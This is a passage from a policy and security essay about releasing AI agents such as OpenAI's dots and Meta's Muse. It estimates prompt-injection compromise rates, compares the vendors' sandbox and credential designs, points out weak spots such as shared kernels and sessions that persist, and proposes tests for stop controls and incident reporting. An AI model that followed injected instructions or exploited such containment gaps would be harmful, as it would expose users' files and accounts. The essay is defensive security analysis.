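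Anthropic reported a rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, so using 0.1% here is not pessimistic. Willison, commenting on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, calls stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security. In this example, it would leave 100,000 compromises a month.

The number of encounters is the least certain figure. If each agent opened 1,000 random web pages a month, and one page in 78,000 contained an injection, as in the crawl that Seip and colleagues cite, there would be only about 130 compromises. If an attacker emailed every user once a week, there would be more than 40,000. The encounters are also not independent. An email that works on one agent will often work on others that use the same model, so a vendor might see few compromises for several months and then many within a few days.

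Improving the model can't solve this on its own, partly because nobody could verify the improvement. Reducing 10,000 compromises a month to ten would require an attack success rate of one in a million. To support that rate at 95% confidence, testers would need about three million attempts without a success. Gray Swan's public competition produced about an eleventh as many attempts.

Containment reduces the harm from each compromise. In a hypothetical example, a compromise costs an average of £2,000 when the agent works on the user's everyday desktop, but £20 when it can only falsify amounts in one spreadsheet.

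| Where the agent works | Compromises a month | What the attacker can affect | Total cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday desktop with all logins | 10,000 | Files, email and every open account | £20 million |
| Virtual machine with one task's files | 10,000 | Amounts in one spreadsheet | £200,000 |

The model obeys the attacker equally often in both rows. Containment might lower the count indirectly if attackers lost interest, but a vendor shouldn't assume this will happen. A vendor can understate the count by including only attacks that reached their goal, so the sheet above lists the seven searches for the tax return even though they found nothing.

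### How Windows agents, Dots and Muse were released

Microsoft released its Windows agent features cautiously. In its December 2025 preview documentation, Microsoft describes a setting that is off by default and that only an administrator can turn on. It also promises more detailed security and privacy controls before general release. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reports the company's warning that only people who understand the security implications should enable the setting. But when an administrator turns it on, it applies to everyone who uses the computer, including people who never saw the warning.

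The preview also exposed faults while few people were using it. On some company computers, for instance, profiles created for the agent's accounts remained after the conversation ended. A product that did this would fail the requirement to leave nothing behind.

Consumer agents have spread much faster. OpenAI's dots, assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations, launched in September 2026, first for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the release was limited because dots need a lot of computing power and because a small release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, administrators at companies on the Enterprise plan had to enable dots during a preview. From 18 November, dots were available unless an administrator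 opted out.

*OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes the release as worldwide. The company credited the release to more efficient models. OpenAI may also have had security criteria for each stage, but a buyer could not use the models' efficiency to judge whether the product was ready.

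On the same day, Dots gained the ability to sign in to websites with saved passwords. Under the procedure above, a new capability and a much larger group of users would each require a retest. Introducing them together also loses some of the benefit of a staged release, because the September group's experience provides no evidence about a feature it didn't have.

Meta's Muse grew even faster. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October, six weeks after launch, that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts.

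OpenAI's main published account of its security is *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), and Meta's is *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026).

| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | A protected workspace on its own cloud computer | A container inside a virtual machine dedicated to one user |
| Credentials | With 1Password, the model doesn't see the password | The agent doesn't see real credentials |
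| Control of actions | The user's own rules, and a separate check before the dot acts | Sentinel, a component that handles all outside contact and that the agent can't override |
| Admitted risk | Protections reduce the risk from hidden instructions but don't remove it | Muse will still make mistakes, and attackers will sometimes target it through the data it reads |

A tester could turn several of these statements into requirements, but the products would not meet all the requirements in earlier sections. For example, Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot needs approval only once for each sign-in, and then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, but the credential requirement is that access must end within five seconds of the task ending.

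The difficulty is partly in the requirement, because an assistant that works all the time has no obvious end to its task. A specification for such agents could give each standing job, such as watching for cheaper flights, its own permissions that expire daily. Renewing them would be a nuisance for the user, but a forgotten job would lose its access by the next day.

Muse is rightly designed on the assumption that an attacker may control the agent. An administrator inside its container has no special rights outside it. But the container shares a virtual machine and a kernel with the services that hold the user's credentials. A kernel flaw could therefore expose everything that user has connected to Muse, though reaching another user's machine would take a further flaw. Muse can also write its own connectors, so a tester should check whether it can use a new one before the user approves it.

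Some evidence suggests that attacks on Muse work. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which predates the agent, describes the underlying model as susceptible to adaptive attacks and prompt injection when it used tools. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, reports that injections occasionally got past the guardrails in tests before launch. Neither source gives a rate that could be used in the formula. Meta also pays outsiders to find flaws, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. Rewards of that size should attract skilled testers, but a bounty doesn't measure how many attacks people tried before one worked.

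Regulators have so far asked for little. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* reports that the UK's data protection regulator announced a voluntary monitoring scheme for dots on 2 December, in almost the same words it had used for Muse eight days earlier. KBY Technologies considers the scheme less demanding than it sounds.

### Whether to wait, and whether to make conformance mandatory

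Both products arrived too early by the standard of the Five Eyes agencies, which advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA also warns against giving agents broad access, especially to sensitive data. An assistant that reads its user's email is well outside that advice. The agencies' caution makes most sense while there is no agreed standard to test products against, and NIST hasn't yet posted an outline for its single-agent overlay.

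Anthropic argues that delaying deployment also means losing benefits. It would once have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but a year later such access was routine and its developers were more productive. As agents take on the work of whole teams, the company expects the benefits of using them to far outweigh the risks, provided that vendors can make them safe. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from this conclusion. However, it also applied the same reasoning against its own interest when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the damage the model could do.

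The benefits lost by delaying release are easy to underestimate. If an agent saved each of 10 million users an hour a month, it would save 1,000 hours for every compromise in the earlier calculation. At almost any hourly wage, that is worth more than the £2,000 lost per compromise on an everyday desktop. But the gains and losses go to different people. A client whose letters were in the designer's mailbox gains nothing from the designer's saved hour and never agreed to the risk. The contained agent saves much of the same time with a hundredth of the loss, so this is a stronger argument for releasing contained agents than for releasing agents quickly.

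It also suggests a better reading of the agencies' advice. Receipts are sensitive documents, so taken literally, the advice would forbid the designer's task even in a virtual machine with no network. A drafter should instead define a low-risk task by how much damage the agent could do.

Almost all the requirements discussed here are voluntary, and there are good reasons to make some of them law. Buyers can't tell whether a sandbox works, vendors who skip the tests can launch earlier, and some of the harm falls on people who never chose the product. But a legal standard could tie developers to today's designs, and certification would be far harder to afford for volunteers who maintain an open-source agent than for Meta. Users might also give an agent more access because it is certified.

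These objections apply much less to the absolute requirements. A script can check most of them overnight, they don't depend on which model is current, and any competent design can meet them. A law could require them, along with incident reporting, for products with more than, say, a million users. The law should also require vendors to publish attack success rates but not set a maximum, because the rate depends heavily on the attacks chosen. Platform owners can act sooner. Microsoft, for example, already requires a signature to use its agent features and could ask for a conformance sheet as well.

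### Rewarding results instead of paperwork

A conformance sheet, mandatory or not, could become a form that vendors learn to fill in if a document can satisfy its items, such as "the vendor has a network policy". Tests of outcomes are harder to satisfy on paper. In early versions of Anthropic's sandbox software, an auditor who read a policy that allowed no domains would have passed it, but a tester who made one web request would have found the network open.

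Vendors can still prepare for a known test by blocking the decoy file's name or sending the tester a specially hardened version. Testers should therefore install the product as ordinary customers do and keep some of their attacks unpublished until after the test. Neither precaution helps with attacks that nobody has thought of or with harm that software can't detect, such as a summary that misleads without containing a false statement.

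Testers also need some documentation from the vendor, including a list of the programs that run outside the sandbox. The list tells them what to attack, and they can then look for programs missing from it. A script can't establish whether anyone at the vendor reads incident reports, but a tester can send one and see how the vendor responds.

### What has to work on the first day

Four support functions that vendors often add after launch have to be in place when the first user starts an agent, because an attacker may also have started it by then.

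The stop control matters more as users gain experience. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They supervise by stepping in when something looks wrong, which works only if the agent stops immediately. OpenAI lets users pause a dot at any time. But users can't interrupt an agent that works while they sleep, so the vendor also needs a way to stop every agent that runs a certain model or connector. This control should only be able to stop agents, since an attacker who took it over could otherwise give orders to millions of them.

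Stopping the agent also has to revoke its credentials. Clearing a dot's cookies, for example, doesn't necessarily end the session on the website's server.

A specification should define a reportable incident as any action outside the user's grants, whatever caused it. The definition of a "control incident" from NIST, NSA and CISA would exclude some of these actions. It covers significant actions by an agent that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and it counts actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. That makes sense for studying models that misbehave by themselves, but a vendor who used it would not have to report the stolen tax return. Vendors can report blocked actions as a monthly total, since individual reports could run to thousands. When a limit fails, the vendor should tell the affected people and publish what happened.

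The three agencies also recommend giving outsiders a way to report problems. In the receipts example, the accountant, who has no account with the vendor, may be the first to notice a false amount.

Agents need updates because new attacks appear after release. OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards after finding a new class of prompt injection. Such an update is a reason to retest, which could delay an urgent fix. If the update doesn't widen any permission, the vendor can run the automated containment tests before releasing it and finish the model tests within two weeks.

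From the first day, the user can stop the agent, and everything it has started, within five seconds, using a control the agent can't operate. The vendor can do the same for all users at once. Stopping an agent revokes its credentials, and the agent resumes only after its limits pass an automatic check. Anyone can report an incident without an account, and a person replies within one working day. Security updates reach every agent within 48 hours, and an agent that can't install one stops.

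The tester starts a task with several subagents and a job scheduled for the next morning, copies the agent's credential to another computer, and presses stop. The agent and its subagents must stop within five seconds, the copied credential must fail, and the scheduled job must not run. The vendor then stops 1,000 test agents at once. The tester also reports a false amount from an ordinary email address, and a person must answer by the next working day. Finally, the tester blocks an update on one computer, and the agent there must stop within 48 hours.
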